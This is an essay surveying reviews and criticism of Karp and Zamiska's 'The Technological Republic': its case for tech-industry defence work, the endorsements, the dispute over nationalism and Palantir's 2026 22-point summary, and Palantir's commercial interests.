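# Reviews and Criticism of Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska's "The Technological Republic"

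## What the book argues and why its supporters praised it

*The Technological Republic: Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West* is a political treatise by Alexander C. Karp and Nicholas W. Zamiska, published in the United States by Crown Currency in February 2025. Karp is chief executive and a co-founder of Palantir Technologies, which started in Palo Alto in 2003 and builds data and AI software for defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries, and for commercial customers. He has a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University in Frankfurt. Zamiska is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and legal counsel to the chief executive's office. Karp and Zamiska argue that the American software industry grew out of the state's defence work, drifted into consumer products, and now has a duty to return to that work. Penguin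 Random House (2025) advertises the book as an instant number one New York Times bestseller. It drew a second and much larger wave of reaction in April 2026, when Palantir posted a 22-point summary of it on X.

### The argument

Karp and Zamiska begin with the history of Silicon Valley's ties to the military. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, about the "unique experiment" of directing science towards war, and saw no reason why its lessons could not also be used in peacetime. Karp and Zamiska describe Silicon Valley's rise as part of the partnership between government and science that followed. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division was in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the war, factories in Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's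 ballistic missiles. Air Force money supported Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", an early sketch of how people and computers might think together, and in 1962 the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA hired him. Lockheed, Westinghouse and others still had thousands of people working on weapons in the valley into the 1990s. Karp and Zamiska say the technology industry has since left this history out of its account of itself.

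Then the industry turned to the consumer. Founders raised enormous sums and hired talented engineers to build photo-sharing apps, advertising systems and food delivery. Over the same period, government pulled back from space travel, medical research and military software, and Karp and Zamiska say the market did not fill the gap. They give two main causes. After the Second World War, the interests and instincts of the American elite moved away from those of everyone else, and in the 1960s and 1970s critics took apart the older idea of an American or Western identity. Karp and Zamiska think it was right to start dismantling the privilege bound up with that identity, but they complain that nobody replaced the identity itself, leaving a generation of engineers who knew only what they opposed.

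The central claim of "The Technological Republic" is that the "engineering elite", the founders and engineers of Silicon Valley, has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the defence of the nation. It must also help state a "national project", meaning a shared answer to what the country is, what it values and what it stands for. Part of the argument is that the industry owes the state for making its rise possible. What Fairchild and Lockheed owed does not obviously bind a programmer who started work last year, so the book adds that today's engineers are free riders, who live under the protection of the American military and bear none of its burdens.

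Karp and Zamiska also borrow an argument about legitimacy from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that governments risk losing the public's consent when they fail to deliver what they have promised. They write that the public will forgive a ruling class a good deal as long as it provides growth and security, which in this century requires good software. Engineers who refuse to help therefore weaken the institutions that their own companies depend on.

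The state also has an obligation, which is to learn from the culture of the better technology companies. Karp and Zamiska describe that culture as an obsession with outcomes and a dislike of theatre. These companies give authority to the people on the edge of an organisation who are closest to the problem, and they prefer small, imperfect progress to long disputes about principle. A "technological republic" is the book's term for a country in which the state and technology companies work together in this way on shared national aims.

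The book has four parts. "The Software Century" covers the software industry's loss of national purpose and the arrival of AI weapons, and "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind" covers the cultural retreat behind that loss. "The Engineering Mindset" describes the working habits of Palantir and similar firms, and "Rebuilding the Technological Republic" discusses how to restore that purpose. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska describe Palantir's software and its work in the world as action, and the book as the beginnings of the theory.

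### The case at its strongest

The supporters' best material concerns where talent and money go. Advertisers and shoppers pay for apps, but no individual customer buys national defence, so an industry that follows its customers will produce too little of it. In *Urgently needed*, George F. Will, a conservative columnist for the Washington Post, cites figures from the book showing that YouTube earned $959 million in 2022 from advertising aimed at 31.4 million children under 12, while the Pentagon gave a fifth of one percent of its 2024 budget to artificial intelligence. The F-35, a manned fighter that dates from the 1990s, is supposed to fly until 2088, but Karp expects swarms of cheap drones long before then.

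A second argument is that staying out of defence work is itself a choice with consequences. Brian Stewart, a political writer in New York, opens his review with Google's decision in 2018 to drop a Pentagon AI contract after its employees protested. Stewart (2025), in *Deprograming Patriotism*, then retells an argument by Peter Thiel, Karp's co-founder at Palantir. Google had recently opened an AI laboratory in Beijing, and China's policy of "civil-military fusion" requires researchers there to share their work with the army. On this view, Google had not stayed neutral, because it had declined to help one military and exposed itself to helping another. The strength of this argument depends on whether the laboratory passed anything on, which the policy alone cannot establish. But it does challenge the idea that engineers can avoid complicity by working on something else.

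Aaron Voloj Dessauer, a law professor at Florida State University who teaches national security law, makes the same point with two questions from the book. If the United States ever has to fight a war, wouldn't the world be better off if it won? And would you rather live in an order dominated by America or by China? In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, he writes that the American left should be able to answer these questions as readily as the right.

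Dessauer is also persuaded by the chapters on military purchasing, where Karp and Zamiska can draw on their own experience. US special forces in Afghanistan wanted Palantir's software for finding roadside bombs, but Pentagon officials repeatedly chose an inferior system from a large contractor. The military started to take commercial products seriously only after Palantir and SpaceX sued. Palantir gains from this story, but the complaint about procurement is common, and Dessauer adds cases that don't involve the company, such as $30 million jets that flew in the Iraq War without the basic GPS navigation any civilian could buy.

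Several reviewers most liked the book's politics, because it fitted neither party. Karp has in the past called himself a socialist, and he has given large sums to the Democrats and voted against Donald Trump. Stewart reads the book as an attack on "market triumphalism" as much as a defence of the American system, and thinks it commands attention for that reason. Will expects it to annoy progressives, by telling them to take defence seriously, and conservatives, by calling them away from "an exclusively market-focused individualism". He compares it to Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind*, the 1987 bestseller about universities that had stopped believing in anything, and writes that no cultural critique since has been "as sweeping". The Acton Institute's *Our Technofounder Future* notes that the title of Part II alludes to Bloom. Will discloses in his column that his son is a lawyer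 at Palantir.

Alex Rosado, reviewing *The Technological Republic* for the Kirk Center, a conservative institute, read it as a case for liberal education. He enjoyed the digressions on honeybee swarms and improv comedy manuals, and took from them that engineers need the humanities to ask whether something they can build is worth building. He notes that almost half of Harvard graduates go into finance or consulting, which he sees as a sign of how narrow the alternative to a liberal education has become.

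Anna Gát, founder of the culture start-up Interintellect, strayed further from the text. In her reading, in Quillette's *How Alex Karp Defeated European Defeatism* (2025), the book's central thesis is that a victorious America imported Critical Theory, the philosophy of Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, from a continent that had just lost everything, and so taught its own elite to distrust strength. But Karp and Zamiska say in the preface that their central argument is that the software industry should rebuild its relationship with government. Gát's reading fits the mood of Part II better than it fits the book as a whole.

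### Endorsements and cover quotations

Prominent people praised the hardback before publication, though not always for the same reasons. The fullest versions of their comments are in the front pages of the British edition. Walter Isaacson, the biographer, welcomed a return to the cooperation of the Second World War for the sake of "national welfare and democratic goals". Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, wanted engineers to make sure that digital technology strengthens democratic freedoms. The historian Niall Ferguson read the book as a call for a second Manhattan Project that would let America win the coming wars fought with AI. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, admired Karp as a polymath and freethinker.

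James Mattis, the retired Marine general and former defence secretary, compared the makers of shopping websites to passengers fighting over the best stateroom on the Titanic. He called the book essential but said readers "may not agree with every observation". Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was the most guarded, finding "instructive lessons and intellectual arguments for all of us to consider". Publishers collect such endorsements to sell books, so they are decent evidence of who was willing to support Karp publicly in early 2025 but weaker evidence that the book's argument is sound.

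Investors and technology executives also offered praise. The 2026 paperback carries endorsements from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who called the book "essential reading in the age of AI", and from the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who instead praised Palantir as one of the most consequential companies in America. Others in defence technology make a similar case. In the Hoover Institution's *Palmer Luckey Wants America to Win*, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, talks of a "national divorce" between technology and national security. *Why Silicon Valley Turned Against Defense and How We're Fixing It*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes decades of alliance between Silicon Valley and defence, followed by fifteen years of hostility and a change of heart after Covid and the war in Ukraine. *Alex Karp's Technopolitik* (2025),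 a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats the book as a useful gauge of this mood in "an ascendant faction of the tech world".

The quotations on the covers are less reliable than the fuller versions inside the book. The hardback jacket describes Ferguson's Manhattan Project only as one "for the AI Age", omitting his reference to victory in future wars, and it also omits Mattis's caveat. The front of the paperback quotes the Financial Times as calling the book "Fascinating", but the fuller quotation inside reads "fascinating, if at times disturbing". The cover also quotes the Times Literary Supplement as saying that *The Technological Republic* "is far too important to ignore". In the longer version, the subject of that sentence is "It", and the sentence before is about Karp and Zamiska's vision for meeting the challenge of AI, so the reviewer may have meant the vision,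 and neither reading implies that the reviewer agreed with it.

Even the publisher's excerpt from the New Yorker review is mixed. It describes the book as "equal parts company lore, jeremiad and homily" and calls it "more cogent and original" on how Silicon Valley failed the nation than on how the nation failed Silicon Valley. The Wall Street Journal's phrases, "no less ambitious than a new treatise in political theory" and "a cri de coeur", describe the book's scale and tone without judging its merits. The paperback also credits the comparison with Bloom to the Washington Post, without naming Will or including his disclosure. A buyer who reads only the covers would think several of these reviewers supported the book more firmly than their own words show.

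### Sympathetic readers with reservations

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who liked the book. Alex Priou, who writes on political philosophy, calls its spirit "manifestly noble" but doubts its history. America can rebuild a technological republic only if it was one before. Karp and Zamiska say it was from the start, and Stewart accepts this. The book's evidence is that Jefferson designed sundials, Franklin experimented with electricity and Madison took nearly forty measurements of a dissected weasel. Priou replies that this shows a national taste for tinkering, not a form of government. The Constitution's patent clause protects inventors' private rights without requiring anything in return, and even a national bank was controversial in the founders' day, let alone an agency like DARPA. He finds a closer precedent in the German writer Ernst Jünger, whose essay "Total Mobilization"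 admired America's ability to organise its workers and industry for war.

Priou seems right about the founders, so Karp and Zamiska can't fairly present their programme as a return to the country's origins. Their claim of a debt to the state survives, because it rests on strong evidence from the contracts and missile factories of the 1940s to the 1990s. Priou also allows that circumstances may force America to adopt such a programme anyway.

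Hollis Robbins, a scholar of nineteenth-century American literature, agrees with most of the book's diagnosis and asks who is to blame. In *The Technological Republic (Review)*, she is bothered by "the noun phrases and passive voice". Karp and Zamiska report that the share of American graduates with humanities degrees halved between 1966 and 2010, from 14 to 7 percent, and name "the market" as the cause. Robbins points out that Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a merchant "is not necessarily the citizen of any particular country". On this reading, the pursuit of profit is enough to explain indifference to the nation, without the campus radicals of the 1960s.

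The remedy depends on what drove engineers away from defence. Contracts might be enough to bring them back if the cause was money and bad procurement, but only a change of culture will do so if the cause was cultural. Events around the time of publication fit the first explanation rather well, because technology firms were moving into defence without a renewed national identity. Dessauer notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all announced work with the US military, and that a Pentagon unit set up in 2015 to buy from start-ups had helped several of those start-ups grow into large defence companies. He is unsure whether the firms' conversion is sincere or only the latest corporate fashion, and he suspects that many of their employees remain reluctant. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews made the related point that DARPA has long made good use of people from the technology sector, and that the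 book pays too little attention to it as a model.

Dessauer's own reservation is about the national project. Karp and Zamiska say they want to discuss what Americans share beyond a commitment to liberalism, but he thinks they never fully say what that is. A full answer would have had to address dissent. Henry David Thoreau opposed the Mexican-American War, and technology workers have protested against military contracts, and defenders of both have called this love of country. Dessauer asks when, if ever, refusing to cooperate with the government is patriotic. He politely presents the question as one for a sequel, but it is more serious than that, because Karp and Zamiska treat engineers who turn down military work as people without convictions. Some of those engineers plainly had a conviction and acted on it at some risk to their careers.

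Robbins writes that Karp and Zamiska want to revive shared stories, beauty and virtue, and also to build an "ownership society" in which leaders must have a stake in the outcome. She teaches those stories, in smaller and smaller classrooms, but cannot find her own place in the republic they describe. *Book Review* (2026), a scholarly review essay, is suspicious of what Karp and Zamiska leave unsaid, but it likewise credits them with drawing public attention to the place of the humanities in engineering education.

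Arnold Kling, an economist writing for Econlib, had hoped to learn how Palantir got through the slow purchasing committees of large organisations, and what Karp and Zamiska would tell officials whose agencies cannot keep up with AI. He ends by questioning whether a partnership between engineers and political leaders is the solution at all: "What role would it leave for the rest of us?" Priou similarly objects that Karp and Zamiska say a great deal about how technologists should organise themselves and very little about how the people should. In their opening chapter, the public receives growth and security and withdraws its consent if they fail to arrive, but has no evident part in deciding what the national project is.

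## The dispute over nationalism and Western culture

Critics of the national project often make two complaints in the same paragraph. They call it empty because Karp and Zamiska demand shared values without naming them, and dangerous because the book asks for national unity while taking for granted a liberal democracy that was coming under attack. The complaints are in tension, because being more definite about what Americans should believe would address the first but would probably worry critics more about the second. The first complaint was common among reviewers in 2025. The second also appeared then, but it became the main complaint in April 2026, when Palantir posted its 22-point summary.

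### The missing values

Tanner Greer, a conservative writer, makes the fullest case that the project is empty, though he would like it to succeed. He accepts that Silicon Valley's engineers owe their country loyalty and waste their talent on trivial products. In *Book Notes*, a post on his blog The Scholar's Stage, he describes the young founders of "the Gundo", a cluster of hardware start-ups in El Segundo near Los Angeles, as eager for ideas to guide their work. He thinks the time was right for a book called *The Technological Republic*, but that the one Karp and Zamiska wrote was by far the most disappointing he had read that year.

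Karp and Zamiska criticize the technology industry for setting aside "vital yet messy questions" about the good life and national identity. Greer finds no answers to these questions in the book. He writes that they want to reassert national values "but never tell us what those values are". His example is the dispute over H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. He sees this as an argument about what the country is and stands for, which the book tells technologists to discuss, but Karp takes no side. Greer writes that "at best this reticence is hypocritical; at worst, it is cowardly."

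In a longer essay, *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite* (American Affairs, Winter 2025), Greer reads the book as a call for a new governing class. He says that any such class needs a political coalition, an economic base and a culture of its own. The coalition is the voters and allies the class owes allegiance to and has influence over. The economic base makes its members rich and gives them common interests, and the culture comes from institutions, rituals and customs that set them apart from the rest of the country. The class needs the coalition and the economic base to have the power to lead, and it needs the economic base and the culture to act as a class.

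His model is the "Eastern Establishment", the network of industrialists, bankers and politicians that he says dominated the United States for seventy years after the Civil War. Before the war, the American rich were mostly local. In 1860 no more than half a dozen railroads crossed a state border, and many of the wealthiest northern families depended on southern cotton. The war brought young patricians, financiers and railroad men together. Afterwards the Republican Party gave them a coalition, held together partly by tariffs that protected small and large manufacturers and funded Union veterans' pensions. Railroads and a national market gave them an economic base. Clubs, frequent intermarriage and boarding schools such as Groton, founded in 1884, gave their children a common culture.

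Karp and Zamiska's proposals look slight by comparison. Silicon Valley has the money, but Greer says the book never explains how a "culturally progressive, immigrant-heavy industry" would come to identify with the nation, or what political arrangements would tie it to the state. The book's only concrete suggestion for keeping talented people attached to the country is a core curriculum in the Western tradition at the top universities. Greer calls this "thin gruel" and points out that a failure to read Plato and Homer does not explain the lack of national feeling in John Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who defended slavery and states' rights.

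Greer's history also supports Priou's doubts about the founders. He argues that the Constitution only laid the groundwork for a technological republic, which arrived with the railroads and factories. But he also says that total war created the old elite's public spirit and that the schools only passed it on. Since he does not propose another war, his essay explains why a reading list won't produce a governing class but is weaker on what would.

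Geoff Kabaservice (2026), who writes for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, replies to Greer in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*. He considers Greer's criticism of Karp more insightful than most criticism from the left, but thinks Greer makes the old elite sound far more united than it was. Its companies competed viciously and were often divided internally. At Corning Glass Works, according to family lore, the president refused to have any "damned college graduates" working for him, and his sons had to recruit scientists behind his back. Populists, Progressives and the labour movement fought the industrial order almost from the start, and Republican presidents supported some of the limits on it.

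Kabaservice prefers the establishment that held power from 1940 to 1970, which the Depression and the Second World War had chastened and which opened its ranks to talented outsiders. He also raises a problem for any coalition led by technologists. In 1925 Ford employed roughly three in every 2,000 Americans and paid them well, whereas today's technology companies have small, highly educated core workforces and are building AI that threatens many other people's jobs. A national project would have to offer those people something. Kabaservice does answer Greer's question about values. He thinks an elite should put the national good above its own class interests and protect society from the worst disruptions of capitalism.

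Before the book came out, Greer and the political scientist Henry Farrell argued about what Silicon Valley reads, and their argument may help explain why the book is so vague. Greer claimed that the Valley's founders share a loose canon of books, which teaches them how to think of themselves as an elite. In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, Farrell replied that wanting to read is different from wanting to seem well read, and that in Silicon Valley seeming well read can help someone win over investors and mentors. He was not writing about Karp, but if he is right, such a culture would reward a book that looks learned and commits to little, and Greer may be blaming cowardice for vagueness that incentives explain.

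Part of Greer's charge goes too far, because Karp and Zamiska do name some values. In their preface, they describe a "firm and uncontroversial commitment to liberalism", including individual rights and fairness, and ask what Americans share beyond that. The gap is in their answer to that question. Critics who find the book dangerous are more troubled by the description of this commitment as "uncontroversial".

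### Taking liberalism for granted

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, reviewed the book for the Bulwark in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future* (2025). He begins by recalling that Karp said on television on 18 February 2025, while promoting the book, that the West "is obviously superior", and that ten days later President Trump and Vice President Vance berated Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, in the Oval Office. Barthold writes that before the meeting one might have said the West stood for liberty and democracy against tyranny, but that afterwards its supposed leader was starting to look like the Russian regime Zelensky was fighting.

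Barthold grants that a year earlier the book might have passed for a self-serving but reasonable plea for national pride. But Karp and Zamiska want the left to "unwind" its scepticism of the American project, and by the time the book came out, the right was attacking the separation of powers and due process. His kindest verdict is that they wrote the book for one presidency and published it under another. He also says they take liberalism for granted, just as the people they criticise take security for granted. They complain that faith in liberal values is "too thin and meager" to sustain the human soul, and they are unmoved by a politics that only states which lines it will not cross. Barthold replies that "the lines we will not cross are everything."

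Bad timing doesn't refute an argument about decades of cultural change, and the preface is dated November 2024, the month of the election. The objection is still serious, because the book's central question, what unites Americans beyond liberalism, makes sense only if liberalism already unites them. If it doesn't, a call for national purpose strengthens whoever is in office, and the book says so little about that purpose that they can largely define it themselves. Writing from the right, The American Conservative also connected the book to those in power. It found the book's contrarian pose hollow and observed that the Trump administration's drive for government efficiency could be read as an attempt to carry out the book's advice.

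One of the book's two epigraphs offers a good reply to Barthold. It comes from Michael Sandel, a Harvard philosopher who has long criticised liberals for keeping moral argument out of politics: "Fundamentalists rush in where liberals fear to tread." Dessauer reads the whole book as building on Sandel. On this reading, liberals who refuse to talk about national purpose leave the subject to people with no liberal commitments, and Trump's return to office is evidence for the book's diagnosis. This seems at least half right, but it makes it more urgent to say what a liberal national identity would contain, and Greer's complaint on that point still stands.

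### The 22-point summary

On 18 April 2026, Palantir's corporate account posted "The Technological Republic, in brief" on X, saying that people often ask about the book. The post had 32 million views by 22 April, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune article, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*.

Much of it repeated the case for defence work, but the points about nations and cultures drew the most criticism. The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted the demand that national service be "a universal duty" and the suggestion that the country "seriously consider moving away from an all-volunteer force". DW's *Palantir* (2026), an explainer from the German public broadcaster, quoted the sentence "The postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone." Palantir argued that Germany's disarmament is doing Europe serious harm and that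 continued Japanese pacifism will shift the balance of power in Asia.

The last two points on the list are about culture. According to point 21, some cultures have produced "vital advances" while others "remain dysfunctional and regressive", but a new dogma forbids anyone to say so. Point 22 is a call to resist "a vacant and hollow pluralism". It includes the claim that America and the West have avoided defining national cultures for half a century in the name of inclusivity, followed by the question "But inclusion into what?"

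In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Dave Karpf (2026), who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, attacked the list that served as a short version of the book. When he read the book itself, he had thought it should have been a tweet. He wrote that nothing in the list would be out of place in "a modern-day Mussolini regime", and that its "gaudy techno-fascism" was probably deliberate, as a signal of loyalty to the Trump administration from a company that wanted its business. Karpf, a critic on the left, also asked which values Palantir proposed to defend, the same gap Greer had found.

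Others used the same label. Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism quoted by DW, called the thread "Technofascism pure!" and said Europe should divest from the company. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, called it an "example of technofascism", according to Al Jazeera's *Technofacism?*. He uses the term more carefully in an academic paper, *Technofascism* (Coeckelbergh, 2026), which argues that AI and other digital technologies have introduced means of control, forms of organisation and ideological patterns with "striking resemblances to historical fascist phenomena".

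Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, shared the post with the comment "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!" In his essay on it, *Palantir and the New Order* (2026), he describes the rise of "cloud capital", networked algorithmic machines that give their owners the power to modify other people's behaviour. He argues that these owners need an ideology to justify their position, as financiers once needed neoliberalism, and he calls it "techlordism". This claim is about whose interests the ideas serve, and it could be true whether or not the ideas are fascist.

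In Britain, where Palantir has large public contracts, MPs compared its manifesto to films and comic books. A newspaper report, *Palantir manifesto described as ‘ramblings of a supervillain’ amid UK contract fears*, also includes the phrase "a parody of a RoboCop film". According to *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* (2026), an account by the campaign group Good Law Project, a cross-party Commons committee soon found a "clear mismatch with UK values" and urged ministers to end the company's health service contract. The committee also objected to the public sector's growing dependence on the firm.

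Few commentators defended the whole list, but some thought the alarm was overdone. The political scientist Daniel Drezner's *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild* criticizes the list but finds some of its points "perfectly anodyne" when read without context. His example is point 8, which says that public servants "need not be our priests" and criticizes how the federal government pays them. Kabaservice read the list partly as a call for other technology leaders to accept their public responsibilities. DW noted that the points on culture resonate with Trump's movement but that others do not pander to it. One warns against looking to politics to nourish the soul, and another asks people to pause rather than celebrate when they defeat an enemy.

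### Did the summary change the book?

Palantir's summary mostly exposed what was already in the book. Point 1's claim that the engineering elite "has an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation" comes word for word from the preface. But the sentence in the preface also includes the national project and the advantage that America shares with its allies, and the next sentence credits the rise of Silicon Valley to "the protection of individual rights against state encroachment". Point 1 leaves all of this out, which makes the passage sound harsher without any new wording.

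The point on national service also loses some of its reasoning. The case for it draws on Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman from New York who wanted to bring back the draft so that every citizen would share the burden of a necessary war. In a passage Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Karp and Zamiska write that since conscription ended in 1973 "a generation of political elites has essentially enlisted others" to fight for them. The book also has a chart of the share of members of Congress who have served in the military. One can reject conscription and still see this as an argument about fairness, aimed at the people who start wars, whereas the phrase "universal duty" sounds much more like an argument for obedience.

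Point 22 leaves out the book's concession that critics of the old national identity had legitimate grievances. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* describes the book's complaint as being that these critics left a void, which made society intolerant of any collective ideology in the name of tolerance. "Hollow pluralism" is a fair name for that complaint, but to someone who has not read the book it can easily sound like hostility to the people whom pluralism protects. Point 21's sentence about cultures that "have produced wonders" has an ellipsis in the middle, which suggests that it too came from a longer passage.

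In the book, Karp and Zamiska offer what they call the beginnings of a theory. The posts on X also differed in their source, because the same opinions came from Palantir's official account. Palantir's software helps American immigration officers track deportations, so a ranking of cultures means something different when the company publishes it.

### Testing the charge of fascism

Scholars disagree about how to define fascism, but most accounts include a myth of national rebirth, contempt for liberal democracy, the cult of a leader and the use of violence against enemies at home. The book echoes some of these elements. Karp and Zamiska describe a decadent elite and a nation that must recover its purpose. First Things' *Technological Nationalism*, a sympathetic review, says that Karp's deeper worry is the triumph of Nietzsche's "Last Man", who wants only comfort and safety. That figure has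 worried many critics of liberal society, including fascists. Barthold found a call for more "veneration for leaders", which he considered dangerous. These themes, along with universal service, a hierarchy of cultures and a union of the state with a powerful industry, help explain why people who read the summary without context thought of the 1930s.

The book's stated doctrine is nevertheless liberal. Karp and Zamiska write in the preface that the protection of individual rights against the state took its modern shape in the West, and they count this in the West's favour, which no fascist would do. Near the end of the book, in a passage quoted by Econlib, they look for "a reconciliation of a commitment to the free market" with the human desire for collective experience. Their list of the old means of making a nation includes "a thriving and free press" along with religion, a shared language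 and military service. They want Germany and Japan to rearm as allies of the United States. They judge cultures by what they have achieved, and the points that caused the outcry do not mention ancestry. Karpf jokes that Karp's America provides for its "volk", but the word is Karpf's own.

His Mussolini test is also too easy to pass, because many harmless proposals, such as better pay for civil servants, could fit into a fascist programme. A distinctively fascist text would contain something that a liberal could not accept, and the nearest candidate is point 21. Liberals condemn particular practices, such as forced marriage, wherever they occur. Calling whole cultures "regressive and harmful" goes further, because it invites the reader to judge people by where they come from. The mention of "subcultures" means that the ranking can also apply to groups of Americans.

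"Fascist" therefore seems the wrong word for the book, and for the summary it is an exaggeration with some basis. Karpf and Mudde were also judging a company and its place in American politics in 2026, and the preface alone cannot settle whether they were right about those. Barthold's narrower criticism is harder to answer. A commitment to liberalism has little effect on a political programme if the people proposing it consider liberalism too uncontroversial to need defending. Karp and Zamiska say that they value individual rights, and that they want a stronger state, a more united nation and a software industry that serves both. They do not say in the preface which should take priority when these conflict.

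## Palantir's interests and the book's treatment of civil liberties

A stronger state that bought more software would also be a better customer for Palantir. The New Republic's *Alex Karp's War for the West* criticizes the book on these grounds, calling it a "gussied-up exercise in industry P.R." Tom MacWright (2026), a software developer who has disliked the company since the early 2010s, summarized the 320-page book in five points, including that Palantir's products are very good and the government likes them, and that governments should spend a lot more on military technology, "including Palantir's". The review in Liberties is more favorable and finds the book's cultural criticism compelling, but says it sometimes reads like "a very long recruiting brochure".

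Karp and Zamiska come close to admitting that last point when they suggest that the cultural emptiness they lament has helped Palantir recruit. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they write that the atomization of daily life "left a lane open for technology firms, including ours" to hire talented people who wanted something other than finance or consulting.

### What the company stands to gain

Palantir reported revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with American regulators. Governments accounted for 54 percent of that and commercial customers for 46 percent. The top twenty of its 954 customers brought in an average of $93.9 million each, together about two-fifths of all revenue. Palantir also tells investors that it intends to "capture an even greater share of U.S. federal government spending" on software.

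On 30 June 2025, four months after the book came out, the Palantir shares held by outside investors were worth about $299.3 billion, roughly 67 times the company's revenue for all of 2025. That price only makes sense if investors expect many years of fast growth, so shareholders gain if governments come to believe they need far more software than they now buy. By May 2026, according to Liberties, Palantir was valued more highly than Boeing, BlackRock or Goldman Sachs.

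The company's dependence on the American government has since fallen. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that revenue rose 96 percent to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Dina (2026), in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, reported that sales to American companies had overtaken sales to the American government. The shift counts against the crudest version of the charge, that Palantir needs the book's programme to survive. It does less to remove the conflict of interest, because government is still a very large part of the business, and a reputation for solving the state's hardest problems probably helps Palantir sell software to companies too.

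### Did Silicon Valley shun the government?

Liberties makes the more damaging charge that the book gets the facts wrong. Karp and Zamiska write that Silicon Valley "made clear its disinterest in the work and challenges of the government". Liberties calls the claim that the Valley shuns such work "a brazen falsehood". It points out that every big technology firm works with the US government, and that together they hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts.

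The book's main evidence is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and that Google left in 2018. Eby (2025) reports in *Palantir's Idea of Peace*, a review for The Nation, that about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it. In leaving, Google cited principles that were supposed to rule out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. At least ten other companies hurried to take up the work, so the Pentagon had willing suppliers. One of them was Palantir, which gained some of the business and whose executives later wrote the book about Google's failure of duty.

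Liberties says that Google aggressively pursued similar contracts once the protests died down, and that in 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, assured Congress that it was "deeply committed to supporting the military and U.S. government". Eby adds that Google shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Another of the book's examples weakens its claim that the technology industry has no interest in government. Karp and Zamiska cite the Microsoft employees who protested against a $22 billion contract to supply the army with augmented reality headsets, but Microsoft had won that contract and went on to develop the headsets.

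Liberties accepts that Karp and Zamiska are right about the culture of the employees. Many engineers around 2018 did not want to work on weapons. But their claim is false if it is about what the companies did, and it was false well before 2025. The difference matters commercially, because only the false claim about companies makes Palantir look like an exception. According to Liberties, Google and Palantir have much the same values, since both answer to shareholders, and are "just different brands". This goes a little far. Google did give up a contract because its staff objected, even if the effect was temporary.

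Eby also objects to the book's favourite precedent, the Manhattan Project. He points out that the government had absolute authority over the technology and the patents, and that nobody was working for stock options. He is wrong to say that the researchers became federal employees, because the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, and DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford. But DuPont charged only its costs plus a one-dollar fee, which helps his case, because a partnership on those terms would not have produced a company worth $300 billion.

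### What a motive to sell can and cannot show

Karp and Zamiska anticipate this criticism in the preface. They write that mixing business with national purpose "makes many uneasy", but answer that "purity comes at a cost". They argue that business leaders who stay out of the most important public debates leave those debates to others, and that those who build powerful technology have "a responsibility to expose and defend their views".

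This is a good answer to anyone who thinks executives should keep quiet, and the book's jacket names Karp and Zamiska's employer. A motive to sell also doesn't refute an argument. A vaccine manufacturer that urges people to get vaccinated may well be right. Readers can judge from the book's reasoning whether engineers owe their country something for its protection, and that reasoning would be no better or worse if someone with nothing to sell had written it.

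Palantir's financial interest matters more for claims that readers have to take on trust. These include how much better its software was than the army's own system in Afghanistan, how reluctant its competitors are, how dangerous the world is, and how much of that danger software would remove. One answer to each of these questions is worth a great deal of money to Palantir, so readers should want a second source, and sometimes there is one. The company's lawsuit over army purchasing left a court record, and the claim about its competitors can be checked against their contracts, which give it little support.

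In his review essay, *Book Review*, Karl Palmås of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reads the book in two ways. In a "surface reading", he takes it more or less at its word and credits it with drawing attention to real concerns, including the social legitimacy of the technology sector and the militarization of engineering. In a "symptomatic reading", he looks for what the book leaves unsaid. The two readings are compatible. Engineers should discuss what their work is for, and they can do so while remembering that Palantir has a stake in the answer.

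The book's discussion of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who created the American nuclear submarine fleet, most needs a suspicious reading. In the early 1980s it came out that he had accepted thousands of dollars in gifts from the defence contractor General Dynamics over sixteen years. By Eby's account, *The Technological Republic* defends him and treats the scandal as a sign that the country cares too much about "administrative rules" and too little about "outcomes and results". Karp and Zamiska, both executives of a defence contractor, are playing down a rule about what defence contractors may give to officials. Such rules exist because officials and suppliers are poor judges of whether a gift has affected the outcome.

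### The case for police software

Karp and Zamiska also put results first in policing. Econlib notes that they are proud of the police's use of Palantir's software, and quotes them calling the opposing view an archetypal "luxury belief". The writer Rob Henderson coined this term for an opinion that gives its well-off holders status while other people bear the harm it causes. On this account, someone in a safe neighbourhood can feel virtuous about keeping advanced software from the police, while people in a dangerous neighbourhood live with crimes it might have helped to solve. Karp and Zamiska fear that society will replace an ethics based on outcomes people care about, such as less hunger, crime and disease, with one that is mostly performance.

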